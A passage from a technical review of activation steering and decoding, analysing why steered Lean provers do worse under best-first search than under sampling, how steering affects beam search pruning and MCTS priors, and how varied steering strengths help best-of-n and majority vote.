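To see how this could happen, take a good tactic of ten tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2. Without a comment, it easily beats a poor tactic with an average of −0.6. Now let the steered model put a comment of thirty tokens in front of the good tactic. English prose leaves more freedom than Lean code, so suppose that the comment's tokens average −1.2. The average for the whole output is

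(10 × (−0.2) + 30 × (−1.2)) / 40 = −0.95

and the good tactic now ranks below the poor one. The model is just as sure of the tactic as it was before. In terms of the condition for swapping two texts' ranks, the comment has changed the good candidate's score by −0.75, and the original gap was only 0.4.

If every candidate had a comment that was equally hard to predict, the order would stay the same, but the gap between good and poor tactics would shrink. With the same thirty-token comment, the poor tactic would score −1.05 and the good one −0.95, a gap of 0.10 instead of 0.40. Small differences in the comments' wording can then decide the ranking, which is the "noisy" part of the explanation. If the good tactic's comment averages −1.6 per token instead of −1.2, its score falls to −1.25, and if it averages −0.8, the score rises to −0.65. In this example, a difference of 0.14 per token between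 two comments is enough to cancel the difference between the tactics.

The loss also grows with each step, because a partial proof's score is the sum of its tactics' averages. Suppose a theorem has a four-step proof in which every step is a good tactic with such a comment. After three steps, the partial proof scores −2.85. Suppose also that every state allows three poor tactics without comments, each scoring −0.6, that lead nowhere. These produce 3 states at −0.6, 9 at −1.2, 27 at −1.8 and 81 at −2.4, so the search would extend 120 dead ends before this partial proof. With a budget of 50 expansions, it would stop one step short of the full proof. Without comments, the same three steps would have scored −0.6, level with the best three dead ends.

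Sampling avoids the problem for a reason that a formula in *Lean-STaR* makes clear. If the model writes a thought t before its tactic a in state s, the probability of the tactic is

p(a | s) = Σ p(t | s) p(a | t, s)

where the sum runs over all possible thoughts. Thirty comment tokens averaging −1.2 have a joint probability of about 1 in 4 quadrillion. The model may still choose the same tactic in most draws, because it can introduce that tactic in an enormous number of ways. Sampling follows the whole sum, whereas the search scores a candidate by the one comment that the model happened to write. The low probability of that comment mostly reflects how many other wordings were available, which has little to do with whether the tactic is any good.

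A tactic can work even if its comment is wrong. Kirtania and Iyer found a few correct formal proofs in which the steered model's comments were wrong. *Lean-STaR* shows a similar case, where a thought contains a calculation error but Lean does the calculation itself. If a step's score includes the comment, a correct step can therefore score lower because of text that has no effect on the proof.

### The same gap after fine-tuning

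If comments cause the trouble, models that write them without activation steering should have it too. *Lean-STaR* describes such models. GPT-4 was given about 50,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs, each with the correct tactic, and wrote a short thought that would lead to each tactic. The researchers fine-tuned InternLM2-7B on these examples to write a thought before every tactic, which produced Lean-CoT. Two further rounds of training, on proofs that the model had found itself, produced the Lean-STaR models. A comparison model, called SFT, learned from Lean proofs without thoughts.

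The experiments tested each model on miniF2F with equal budgets. Best-first search used tactics generated in two ways, by beam search over tokens and by drawing tokens at random.

| Model | Writes thoughts | Best-first, tokens from beam search | Best-first, tokens drawn at random | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | No | 30.3% | 29.1% | 28.7% |
| SFT | No | 30.7% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| Lean-CoT | Yes | 25.4% | 27.0% | 32.8% |
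| Lean-STaR, round 1 | Yes | 26.2% | 29.1% | 34.0% |
| Lean-STaR, round 2 | Yes | 26.2% | 29.5% | 34.8% |

Best-first search does slightly better than sampling for both models that write bare tactics, but clearly worse for all three that write thoughts. Lean-CoT proves 13 fewer theorems than SFT using search with beam-generated tactics, but 8 more using sampling. The estimates for steered InternLM2-7B are similar, with nine fewer using search and nine more using sampling. *Lean-STaR* gives the same explanation, that average log-probability may be an unreliable sign of quality when the output contains thoughts.

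The similarity suggests that much of the gap in the steering experiment comes from the added text, regardless of how the model learned to write it. If so, a steering vector that changed the choice of tactics without adding comments might harm search less, or even help it. Nobody has yet separated the two effects in a steered prover. One way would be to block the steered model from producing the marker that opens a comment, then run the search again.

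In the two best-first columns, generating tokens by beam search rather than drawing them at random raises the result by about one percentage point for bare tactics, but lowers it by 1.6 to 3.3 points for models that write thoughts. This is probably because the 32 places in the beam fill up with rewordings of one thought, all ending in the same tactic, so Lean has fewer different tactics to try. Drawing the tokens at random recovers part of the loss relative to sampling, but best-first search still trails by about five points. The rest must come from how the search ranks states or divides its effort.

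Better scores might not close that remaining gap completely, because thoughts also seem to make the model's attempts more varied. Doubling the number of sampling attempts from 32 to 64 raised the second-round Lean-STaR model's result from 34.8% to 36.1%. SFT with best-first search stayed at 30.7% when the number of tactics per state was doubled. *Lean-STaR* attributes the continued improvement to the diversity that thoughts bring. Sampling starts again from the theorem on each attempt, so that diversity can produce entirely different proofs, while a single search divides one budget among competing branches.

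### How far to trust the numbers

With 244 theorems, a pass rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, if we treat the theorems as a random sample of similar problems. Most of the differences in the steering results are smaller than that. One theorem is 0.41 points, so the change from 26.2% to 26.3% for Llemma-7B is less than one theorem and presumably reflects rounding or averaging over runs. With K = 256, the three StepProver results are 161, 160 and 162 theorems, which are too close to show which procedure is better.

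All the procedures faced the same theorems, so a fairer test would count how many theorems changed from proved to unproved and how many changed the other way. InternLM2-7B had a net loss of nine theorems. If steering lost nine and gained none, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but if it lost twenty and gained eleven, the net loss would be only about 1.6 standard errors. Kirtania and Iyer report that steering led to many new proofs and a corresponding increase in failures, which suggests that many theorems changed in each direction. Steered sampling came out ahead of steered search in all four rows, but the rows share their theorems and two of them share a model, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

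Kirtania and Iyer may also have copied their search baselines instead of running the unsteered models on their own system. Their baselines for Llemma-7B and InternLM2-7B, 26.2% and 30.3%, are identical to the figures that *Lean-STaR* lists from earlier work. This could matter for differences of this size, because repeating a search can change the result. *Lean-STaR* reports 42.6% for its rerun of a published search with another model, InternLM2-plus-7B, compared with 43.4% originally.

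Another comparison with borrowed figures looks mistaken. Versions 1 and 4 list Lean-CoT at 27.0% and Lean-STaR at 29.1% as sampling results. *Lean-STaR* reports those figures for best-first search with randomly drawn tokens, and gives 32.8% and 34.0% for sampling. The listed figures make steered sampling with InternLM2-7B, at 32.4%, look clearly better than fine-tuning on thoughts. Against the sampling results, it is about level with Lean-CoT and a little behind Lean-STaR.

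Version 5 reports a much larger benefit from steering, 66.4% against 48.2% without it. This is hard to reconcile with version 4, which reports 65.9% for the unsteered StepProver at the larger budget. The steered 66.4% equals the version 4 result for K = 256, while the unsteered 48.2% is close to the model's result for K = 2. Version 5 may therefore be comparing a large budget with a small one, in which case most of the 18-point gain would come from the extra attempts.

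The proof counts raise the same doubts. In a passage on search budgets, Kirtania and Iyer report 162 proofs with steering and 117 without at a budget of 600, and 6 with steering and 2 without at a budget of 100. But their breakdown by proof length adds up to 128 proofs for the unsteered StepProver, not 117. And if the budget is the number of expanded states, 2 proofs at a budget of 100 is surprisingly few, because the weaker InternLM2-7B proved 74 theorems with 50 expansions.

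With steering, the number of proofs with fewer than five steps rose from 76 to 94, while the number with more than thirty steps stayed at 11. Kirtania and Iyer suggest that informal reasoning introduces noisy intermediate steps into long proofs. Under best-first search, a penalty that grows with every commented step would produce the same pattern. But the steered proofs total 162, the same as the sampling result in version 4, and sampling has no such penalty. If these are sampling results, the comments may sometimes lead the model to generate worse proof steps, which a better scoring rule would not prevent.

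The evidence that writing natural language hurts best-first search is fairly good, mainly because the gaps in *Lean-STaR* are larger and more consistent. The evidence that steering itself hurts search comes mostly from one model and one difference of about nine theorems. A convincing test would run the original and steered models with both sampling and best-first search, on the same system, with equal budgets and several random seeds.

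### Ways to repair the score

The simplest fix is to average the log-probabilities of only the tactic's own tokens, leaving out the comment. A program can do this easily because Lean marks comments with special symbols, and the run has already produced the log-probability of every token. In the worked example, the good tactic's score would return to −0.2, and it would again rank above the poor one.

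Scoring only the tactic tokens removes the penalty for writing prose, but the score still depends on the comment, because the model computes the tactic's probability with the comment in its context. If the comment describes a bad plan, a tactic that carries it out may still get a very high probability, so the score can't show whether the plan is good.

Another option is to let the steered model propose tactics and have the original model score them after the program deletes the comments. The original model tends not to write comments, so if they stayed in, it would probably find them even less likely than the steered model does, and the penalty would grow. A search with 50 expansions and 32 tactics each would need up to 1,600 extra evaluations, but these take little compute compared with generating the text. The drawback is that this restores the original model's ranking, which Kirtania and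 Iyer wanted to improve. If the original model does rank the right tactic too low, the steered model may propose it without the search ever expanding it.

Trying both repairs would help identify the cause. If search recovers when the steered model scores only the tactic tokens, the comments caused the problem. If it recovers only when the original model does the scoring, steering must have distorted the probabilities of the tactics themselves.

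A prover can also keep the informal reasoning out of the scored text. Simon and colleagues propose a system that first predicts ideas for a proof, from a broad strategy down to a detailed plan, and then gives them to the tactic generator as part of its input. A search that scores only the generated tactics would leave out the probability of the plan's wording. The team has implemented the method but not yet tested how well it works.

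The remaining approach is to add a signal that doesn't come from the tactic generator's probabilities, such as the estimate of remaining steps in *LeanProgress*. The predictor has 1.3 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on successful proofs from best-first search. It reads the current state and the tactics so far, and its estimates are off by about three steps on average. The search then ranks states by

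C = w N + (1 − w) P

where P is the log-probability score, w is the weight of the predictor, and N is −2 times the predicted number of remaining steps divided by the largest possible number. N therefore lies between −2, for a proof that is still far from complete, and 0, for one that is nearly done.

With w = 0.2, this raised the share of theorems proved in a test set from Lean's mathematical library from 41.4% to 45.2%, a gain much larger than the variation between runs, which was less than one point. A weight of 0.5 gave 44.5%. The predictor alone gave only 18.5%, which shows that log-probability is still useful, though imperfect. A state that looks close to completion may still be a poor choice if the tactics that led to it were unpromising.

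None of these experiments involved steering, but the formula limits how much a progress predictor could help. At w = 0.2, the predictor can change the combined score by at most 0.4, enough to offset a difference of 0.5 in P. In the worked example, the good tactic with a comment was 0.35 behind the poor one, so the predictor could put it ahead if the two states differed enough in their distance from a finished proof. After two such steps the gap would be 0.70, too large for any prediction to offset. A weight of 0.5 could offset a gap of up to 2.0, or five such steps. A progress predictor can therefore reduce the effect of comments on short stretches of a proof, but it works better with a corrected log-probability than as a replacement for one.

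### Monte Carlo tree search and the prior

Kirtania and Iyer didn't test steering with Monte Carlo tree search, but for the versions that use the language model's probabilities we can calculate what steering would do. These versions choose the next move by a rule called PUCT, which game-playing programs such as AlphaZero made popular. In proof search, a move is a tactic. A common form of the rule picks the move a with the highest value of

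Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the search so far after move a. P(a) is the prior, the probability the model assigns to a before the search has tried it. N is the number of visits to the current state, n(a) is the number of times the search has chosen a in that state, and c is a constant that weights the second term, a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried.

For a move that the search has never tried, n(a) is zero and the bonus is c P(a) √N. If steering cuts the move's prior to a third, √N must be three times as large to give the same bonus, so the state needs nine times as many visits. For example, with c = 1, the bonus reaches 1.2 after 16 visits if the prior is 0.30, but after 144 visits if the prior is 0.10. If the program makes only 100 visits to that state, the bonus for the move with the lower prior does not reach 1.2.

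A fall of only 1.1 in log-probability cuts a tactic's weight to a third, and comments can easily cause a fall that large. If the program builds its priors from average log-probability, the comment in the worked example lowers the good tactic's score by 0.75, which cuts its weight to a bit less than half before the program rescales the weights to add up to one. Without the rescaling, that tactic would need about 4.5 times as many visits for the same bonus. If the program instead uses the probability of the whole output, the thirty comment tokens reduce the weight to almost zero. Counting only the tactic's tokens avoids both problems.

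A low prior matters less as the search visits a move more often. The bonus shrinks with every visit, so the average result Q(a) gradually counts for more, and a tactic that leads to good results gets more visits despite its low prior. This correction requires useful feedback before the proof is finished. If the only reward is a finished proof, Q stays at zero for every move until the search finds one, and PUCT divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. Cutting a tactic's prior to a third, relative to the others, then cuts its visits relative to theirs to about a third.

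By the same arithmetic, steering helps when the vector raises the probability of the right tactic. If the tactic's prior triples, it gets the same bonus after a ninth as many visits.

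## Beam search from an injected vector, and what pruning does after an edit

Beam search can work well with an edited model, even though, unlike Monte Carlo tree search, it can't return to a branch it dropped because steering made that branch less probable. The first experiments to make a frozen language model reproduce chosen sentences from an injected vector used beam search, and with the largest model they succeeded almost every time.

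### A vector fitted to one sentence

Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, worked with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry an internal state forward. They trained three sizes of model on 50 million sentences of news and froze the weights. For each target sentence x, they then searched for the vector z that maximises

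Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens, z)

where the model adds z to its state at every step. This sum is the target's sequence log-probability in the steered model. Finally, they injected z and let a beam of width five write a text from scratch.

Recovery was measured with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences two texts share and gives 100 to an identical text. With a vector as large as the model's whole state, the large model scored 99.8, the medium one 91.2 and the small one 71.3. Longer sentences were harder to recover, and after one wrong word the model rarely got any later words right.

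Wider beams didn't help, as the scores for each model's best vector size show:

| Model | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.1 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| Medium | 92.4 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| Large | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 |

The slight decline with a beam of 20 suggests that in the failed cases z hadn't made the target the most probable text, and the wider beam found something that scored higher. If pruning had caused most of the failures, the wider beam should have recovered some of the lost sentences.

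A fitted vector can even make a model generate meaningless text. According to Subramani, the large model reproduced sequences of up to about 28 random tokens almost perfectly. Finding the vector was hard because the optimiser that worked was slow, and Adam, the usual choice for training neural networks, gave BLEU scores no higher than 1.

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Subramani, Suresh and Peters applied the method to a small GPT-2 transformer and used greedy decoding instead of beam search. Adding a vector in a middle layer, at the first position only, gave a BLEU score of 99.8, while adding one just before the output layer, at every position, gave 6.7. They suspect that the later edit scores poorly because too little of the network remains after it. The tilt formula supports this, because an edit just before the output layer gives each word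 a bonus that stays the same at every position (leaving normalisation aside). Such an edit can favour the words of a sentence but can't put them in order.

### Why the beam kept the target

The fitting procedure and the beam search used the same score, the sequence log-probability under the steered model. A short calculation shows how much fitting is needed before pruning becomes harmless.

A beam of width K must keep the target's opening if that opening has a probability above 1/(K + 1). The probabilities of all partial texts of a given length add up to at most one, so at most K − 1 other openings can be as probable. An opening is always at least as probable as the full sentence, so a beam of five can't prune a sentence whose total probability exceeds one sixth, which for 20 tokens means about 91% per token. A sentence whose total probability exceeds one half must also rank first.

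These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk*, a study of text that models have memorised, states more loosely that a continuation very likely survives if its score stays near the top for most prefix lengths.

The models in that 2026 study were unedited, but the argument depends only on the scores, so it applies equally to a steered model.

A high likelihood doesn't guarantee the best output. Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026), in *How to get the best and fairest performance*, fitted steering vectors for speech recognition by minimising the model's loss on correct transcripts. On held-out recordings, the loss often kept falling after the error rate had levelled off or begun to rise.

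### Vectors made from average activations

A difference of average activations, by contrast, is computed without reference to the probability of the text we want, so adding it may raise or lower that text's score. In one GPT-2 example, Subramani and colleagues added a vector from positive to negative sentiment while the model reproduced "the taste is excellent!" At strength 1.5 the output became a loop about bitter taste, and at 2.0 it was "the taste is unpleasant."

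Speech recognition makes the comparison easier because each recording has a correct transcript. Herron and colleagues tried difference vectors and fitted vectors on the same three models. Difference vectors barely helped, even when the researchers picked the best layer and strength afterwards. On a set of voice commands, the best of the fitted vectors cut the three models' character error rates from 7.8% to 5.4%, from 5.8% to 3.5% and from 3.9% to 2.7%.

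Difference vectors can work when the data isolate the right contrast. In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) averaged activation differences over pairs of recordings in which speakers with different accents read the same words. Steering with the resulting vector cut the word error rate for Scottish speakers from 26.7% to 6.8%. They appear to have chosen the layer and strength on the same recordings, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. Steering the last encoder layer made errors much worse.

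In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector by subtracting the model's average state under other instructions from its average state under instructions to transcribe. Without a prompt, the vector often made the model transcribe a recording correctly and then continue with invented words. This matters for any search over complete texts, because a complete text's score includes the probability of stopping. If the steered model gives stopping a low probability, the finished transcript's score falls at the last step, and beam search may discard it in favour of unfinished texts.

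### What one pruning step removes

Suppose that the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that steering adds 1 to the logit of C. The probabilities become about 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40. A beam search of width two keeps A and B without steering, but A and C with steering. The steered search can therefore no longer return any text that starts with B, while sampling still starts with B in about 22% of draws.

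The steered model may still prefer a text that starts with B. Let the best next token have probability 0.5 after A, 0.9 after B and 0.4 after C, with no further steering:

| Opening | Original, two tokens | Steered, first token | Steered, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

The text starting with B is the most probable before and after the edit. The original model's beam finds it, but the steered model's beam drops it one token too early and returns the text starting with A. A beam width of three would have kept the B text.

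Pruning can also change at a steering strength that leaves the greedy choice the same. C overtakes B once the shift exceeds log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, but it doesn't overtake A until 0.92. Between those values, the greedy choice is still A, but the beam has dropped B. An experimenter who checks only the greedy output could miss this.

Sampling avoids the permanent loss, but it can take many draws. Ten draws from the steered model have a 92% chance of including at least one that starts with B. But if steering lowers a whole text's log-probability by 5, we need about 150 times as many draws to expect to see it the same number of times.

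### When no practical beam is wide enough

In the last example, widening the beam by one was enough. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases where the necessary width grows exponentially with the length of the text. The beam search in these cases ranks partial texts by a value function, the average reward that the base model would earn by completing each one at random.

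In this example, a base model generates texts of 20 tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A text scores 1 if its first token and its last ten tokens are all 0, 1/512 if its first token is 1, and 0 otherwise. During the first ten steps, an opening that starts with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, which is the probability that the last ten tokens will all be 0. An opening that starts with 1 has twice that value.

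By step ten, 512 different openings start with 1, and all of them rank above every opening that starts with 0. Any beam of width 512 or less therefore discards all the texts that earn a reward of 1 and ends with a reward of 1/512. For texts of H tokens, beam search fails at any width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), which is more than 500 trillion for 100 tokens.

Sampling does much better with the same values. If the program draws each token in proportion to its base probability times its value, it starts with 0 a third of the time. After that start, it never draws a wrong token in the second half, because any text containing one has a value of zero, so a third of all samples get the full reward.

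A second example puts the reward in an exponent, as is common when tuning models towards a reward. Beam search earns 1/2 there and sampling earns about 2/3, a much smaller gap than in the first example. Rohatgi and colleagues also note that beam search beats sampling in some other cases. If the value function instead gave the best reward still reachable from each opening, even a beam of width one would always succeed.

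These examples don't involve steering, but we can build a similar case for steered beam search, which normally ranks by log-probability, not by expected reward. Suppose the first token is B with probability 0.6 or C with probability 0.4, and steering adds 1 to the logit of C, which changes the probabilities to 0.36 and 0.64. Each of the next ten tokens is a choice between two equally likely options. For the ten tokens after that, texts that began with B have only one possible continuation, while texts that began with C keep branching.

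After the ten free choices, all 1,024 openings with C outrank every opening with B, so a beam of 1,024 keeps none with B. Yet each complete text with B has a probability of about 1 in 2,900, compared with 1 in 1.6 million for each text with C. Before the edit, the openings with B ranked first, so even a narrow beam would have kept some. Swapping the order of two tokens can therefore make a wide beam drop much more probable texts if many openings of nearly equal probability follow. Real text branches far less evenly, so the example shows only that such a failure is possible.

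The success of sampling carries over less well to steering because it depended on knowing the exact average outcome of each choice, which a steering vector doesn't provide. Another example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows how small errors add up even without pruning. A program should choose between two tokens with equal probability, but its value estimate for one of them is 10% too high, which is equivalent to adding 0.095 to that token's logit. The token then appears 52.4% of the time. Given one text of 100 tokens, we could guess with 59% accuracy whether it came from the correct or the distorted program. With 10,000 tokens, the accuracy would be 99%.

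### Beam search on steered models in practice

The clearest measurements come from models that describe images. *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025) tested VISTA on four of them, using greedy decoding, beam search with a width of five, and top-p sampling. VISTA computes a steering vector for each image and mixes logits from late layers into the final ones. The table gives the percentage of 500 captions that mention an object not in the image.

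| Model | Greedy, before → after | Beam search, before → after | Top-p sampling, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.4 → 20.4 | 49.0 → 17.4 | 53.2 → 24.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.2 → 19.8 | 33.0 → 18.4 | 34.8 → 18.4 |
| Shikra | 56.8 → 31.4 | 53.8 → 32.2 | 56.4 → 31.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 38.0 → 27.4 | 37.8 → 26.8 | 46.6 → 29.4 |

The average improvement was about 20 percentage points with beam search, 19 with greedy decoding and 22 with sampling, so beam search doesn't generally cancel the benefit of an edit. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of steering from that of logit mixing. Pruning an acceptable caption also does little harm because an image has many others, whereas a proof or a program may depend on one particular step.

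*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar gains on questions about images. On one of two benchmarks, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 55.1% with a beam of two, from 30.3% to 54.3% with greedy decoding and from 32.3% to 53.1% with sampling. This is a weak test of pruning. On the other benchmark, the unsteered model scored the same with greedy decoding and beam search in all four categories, which suggests that beam search rarely changed the answer.

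There seems to be no published comparison of beam search with sampling for steered translation, speech recognition or code, so the harm from pruning in those tasks has been derived but not measured. Two of the recent speech studies could not have measured it because they did not use beam search. Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *SALSA*, used greedy decoding throughout, and Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, switched beam search off.

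Narrow beams can lose good outputs even in translation without steering. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translation system for an indigenous language of Mexico that sometimes cut words off in the middle. With a beam of four, a fragment that ended early could outscore the full word. A beam of eight kept the full word long enough for its total score to overtake the fragment's, and the errors disappeared from the paper's test set of short forms. However, *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) cites earlier findings that output quality falls when the beam is widened beyond a certain point.

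A test on a steered translation model would need only reference translations and the scores the beam already computes. At each step, the experimenter would compare the steered model's score for the reference up to that point with the lowest score still in the beam, to find where the reference drops out. If the complete reference scores higher than the text the beam returned, pruning removed it, and a wider beam might help. If it scores lower, a more thorough search would only be more certain to return a text that scores above the reference.

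## Best-of-n and majority vote with differently steered candidates

Best-of-n and majority vote avoid the pruning problem of beam search because they compare only complete answers. They also let us steer each candidate differently and use a separate rule to choose among the answers. We don't need to know in advance which vector or strength suits a question, as long as one of the steered candidates is right and the rule selects it.

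### Why varied candidates can help

Suppose that a model answers one question n times, and that answer i is right with probability p_i. If the draws are independent, then

P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If four independent samples each have a 0.2 chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. If different edits leave two samples with no chance of being right and raise the other two to 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but the chance of at least one right answer rises to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Any other uneven split with the same average also gives a chance above 0.59, because the product of the failure chances is largest when they are all equal.

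A small drop in the average can remove this gain. If the two better samples reach only 0.36, the average drops from 0.20 to 0.18, and the chance falls back to 1 − 0.64² = 0.59. If they reach only 0.3, the chance is 0.51, and the unsteered samples are the better choice.

Variety helps more when different edits work on different questions and we don't know which edit will work on which question. For example, positive steering might succeed with probability 0.4 on half the questions and never on the rest, while negative steering does the reverse. Four samples with positive steering would then solve 87% of the first half and none of the second, or 44% overall. Two samples of each kind would solve 64% of all questions.

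The formula assumes that the samples are independent, which holds when the model draws each answer separately. A method that adjusts each sample based on the others can do better. If four samples each have a 0.2 chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct can be as high as 0.8, which happens when no two are ever correct together.

These figures also assume a selection rule that recognises a right answer when there is one, which a majority vote doesn't do. If each edit supplies the same number of samples, an answer's expected share of the votes is its average probability across the edits. The right answer's expected share is 20% in both pools of four above, so the uneven pool has no advantage in expected votes. Pooling helps a majority vote when the edits favour different wrong answers. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.4 under each of two edits, but the first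 edit gives one wrong answer 0.5 and the second gives 0.5 to a different one. With many samples, a vote under either edit alone picks a wrong answer. If we pool the samples, the right answer wins with 40% of the votes, against about 25% for each of those wrong answers.

### Varying the strength of one vector

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, use a vector that runs from direct answers to detailed reasoning, and vary its strength between samples. To build it, they put two instructions in front of each question, one asking for detailed step-by-step reasoning and one for a direct answer. They record the internal states at the last token in every layer under both instructions and subtract one from the other, which gives a difference d_i for question i. The steering vector v is the vector of length one that maximises

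(1/m) Σ (v·d_i)²

where m is the number of questions. It is the line along which the differences are largest on average. The calculation uses the questions but not their answers. Because of the square, v and −v score equally well, so the formula doesn't determine which end of the line stands for more reasoning. This ambiguity doesn't matter for the experiment, because its strengths lie evenly on both sides of zero.

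The edit adds αv to the state of every token and rescales the result to its original length. Larger values of α led to longer answers. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to work out how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB per minute if it stops at 40%, waits 20 minutes and restarts from the beginning. Without steering, it answered 120 minutes. At α = 0.12 it worked through the steps and reached the right answer, 160 minutes, and at α = −0.12 it just stated 120.

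For each question, Liu and colleagues drew steering strengths at random between −0.15 and 0.15 and generated five answers at each. They then chose the final answer by majority vote or by the highest score from a process reward model, which rates the steps of an answer. The baselines applied the same two rules to the same number of unsteered answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, without and with steering. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH500 competition maths problems, and GPQA difficult multiple-choice science questions.

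| Model and rule | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single answer | 30.0 | 74.6 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, majority vote | 39.2 → 42.6 | 86.9 → 89.5 | 31.8 → 37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-n | 36.6 → 41.2 | 79.1 → 90.3 | 34.7 → 39.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, single answer | 74.2 | 85.7 | 33.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, majority vote | 78.6 → 81.4 | 87.9 → 93.1 | 36.9 → 40.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, best-of-n | 77.2 → 80.4 | 91.2 → 95.2 | 34.3 → 41.9 |
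| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, single answer | – | 78.6 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, majority vote | – | 87.1 → 92.7 | 48.5 → 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, best-of-n | – | 88.7 → 93.6 | 41.1 → 47.9 |

Steering does better in all sixteen comparisons. For Llama and Qwen, the average gain is about 4 percentage points with majority vote and 6 with best-of-n. The GPQA subset has only 198 questions, so each gain there is between 7 and 15 questions. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

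The sample counts are uncertain. Twenty strengths with five answers each make 100 answers, but the description of majority vote gives 256 for Llama and Qwen and 100 only for the DeepSeek model. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two counts for unsteered models, and the two papers share an author, so the numbers may have come from there. If the unsteered vote did use 256 answers, it lost despite having the larger sample.

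Majority vote is a strong baseline. On models trained for reasoning, Wang and colleagues found that it beat almost all the more elaborate methods they tried, none of which used a separately trained scorer. They also found that these models' shorter answers to a question were more often right, especially on hard problems, while most general-purpose models showed no clear relation between length and correctness. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to include both positive and negative steering strengths among the candidates.

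We can't tell how much of the gain came from variety, because Liu and colleagues don't report the accuracy at each strength and didn't test a pool in which every sample used the best strength. But varying the chance of success between samples doesn't raise the right answer's expected share of the vote if the average chance stays the same. The gains with majority vote therefore suggest that steering either made right answers more common on average or made wrong answers more varied.

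Steering may also help best-of-n by producing fully written-out solutions, which may be easier for the reward model to score. On GSM8K, the reward model selected a correct answer from Llama's unsteered samples 79.1% of the time, while majority vote was correct 86.9% of the time, so many pools must have contained correct answers that the reward model did not select. Steering raised the best-of-n result to 90.3%. Knowing which steering strengths the selected answers came from would help test whether easier scoring explains part of that gain.

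Liu and colleagues also applied the idea to reflection, where the model reviews a draft solution. Here the edit mixes the states computed with and without the reflection instruction,

h′ = (h + α h_prompt) / (1 + α)

so α = 1 gives equal weight to both. In one example, the draft gave 94 for a problem whose answer is 163. The model repeated 94 at α = 0, found 163 at α = 0.5, and reached 243 at α = 1. A vote over three strengths between 0 and 1 beat a vote over three answers with the ordinary instruction by 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points on the three benchmarks. On GPQA, ordinary reflection made Llama's results worse than the drafts, 28.3% against 31.8%, while the mixed strengths brought them to 32.3%.

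### Pushing parallel samples apart

Varying α moves the samples along a single line. If every sample gets the same vector at the same strength, steering tends to make them more alike. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that more steering consistently reduced the diversity of a model's responses. This fits the earlier calculation, in which probability concentrates on the best-aligned tokens. Two related methods instead give each parallel sample its own vector, chosen so that the samples' internal states move apart.

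Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, measure how far apart the states are by the volume they span. Two vectors span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and the idea extends to any number. If the vectors point in nearly the same direction, the volume is close to zero. The method, SPREAD, maximises the sum of the squared volumes spanned by all subsets of the samples. Counting all subsets prevents a solution in which most samples stay clustered and one moves far away.

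Let the columns of H be the current states h_1 to h_N, and the columns of V the steering vectors v_1 to v_N. The sum over all subsets equals a single determinant, so the problem becomes

maximise log det(I + (H + V)ᵀ(H + V)), with each |v_i| at most r_i

where I is the identity matrix and r_i limits the size of the edit. For two steered states of lengths a and b at an angle θ, the determinant is 1 + a² + b² + a²b² sin²θ. With a and b both 10, widening the angle from 10 to 20 degrees raises it from about 500 to about 1,370. Longer states also raise it, so a larger volume doesn't always mean a wider angle.

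Ho Khanh and colleagues prove that the best vectors always use their full permitted length. Each v_i therefore lies on the surface of a sphere, and the search can stay on that surface, which is where the term "Riemannian" comes from. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate N answers in parallel, and pause after 100, 600, 1,100 and 1,600 tokens to collect the state at the last token of each.
2. Start each v_i in the direction from the average state to h_i, with a little random noise.
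3. Take the samples in turn. Holding the other vectors fixed, compute the direction in which the objective rises fastest, remove the part that would change the length of v_i, and move v_i a short way along its sphere. Repeat this for 20 rounds.
4. Add v_i to every later token of sample i until the next pause.

If the steps are small enough, each one improves the objective. The procedure converges to a point where no small change helps, which isn't necessarily the best solution overall. The calculation takes less than 1.8 seconds for 32 samples, even with states of 16,384 numbers.

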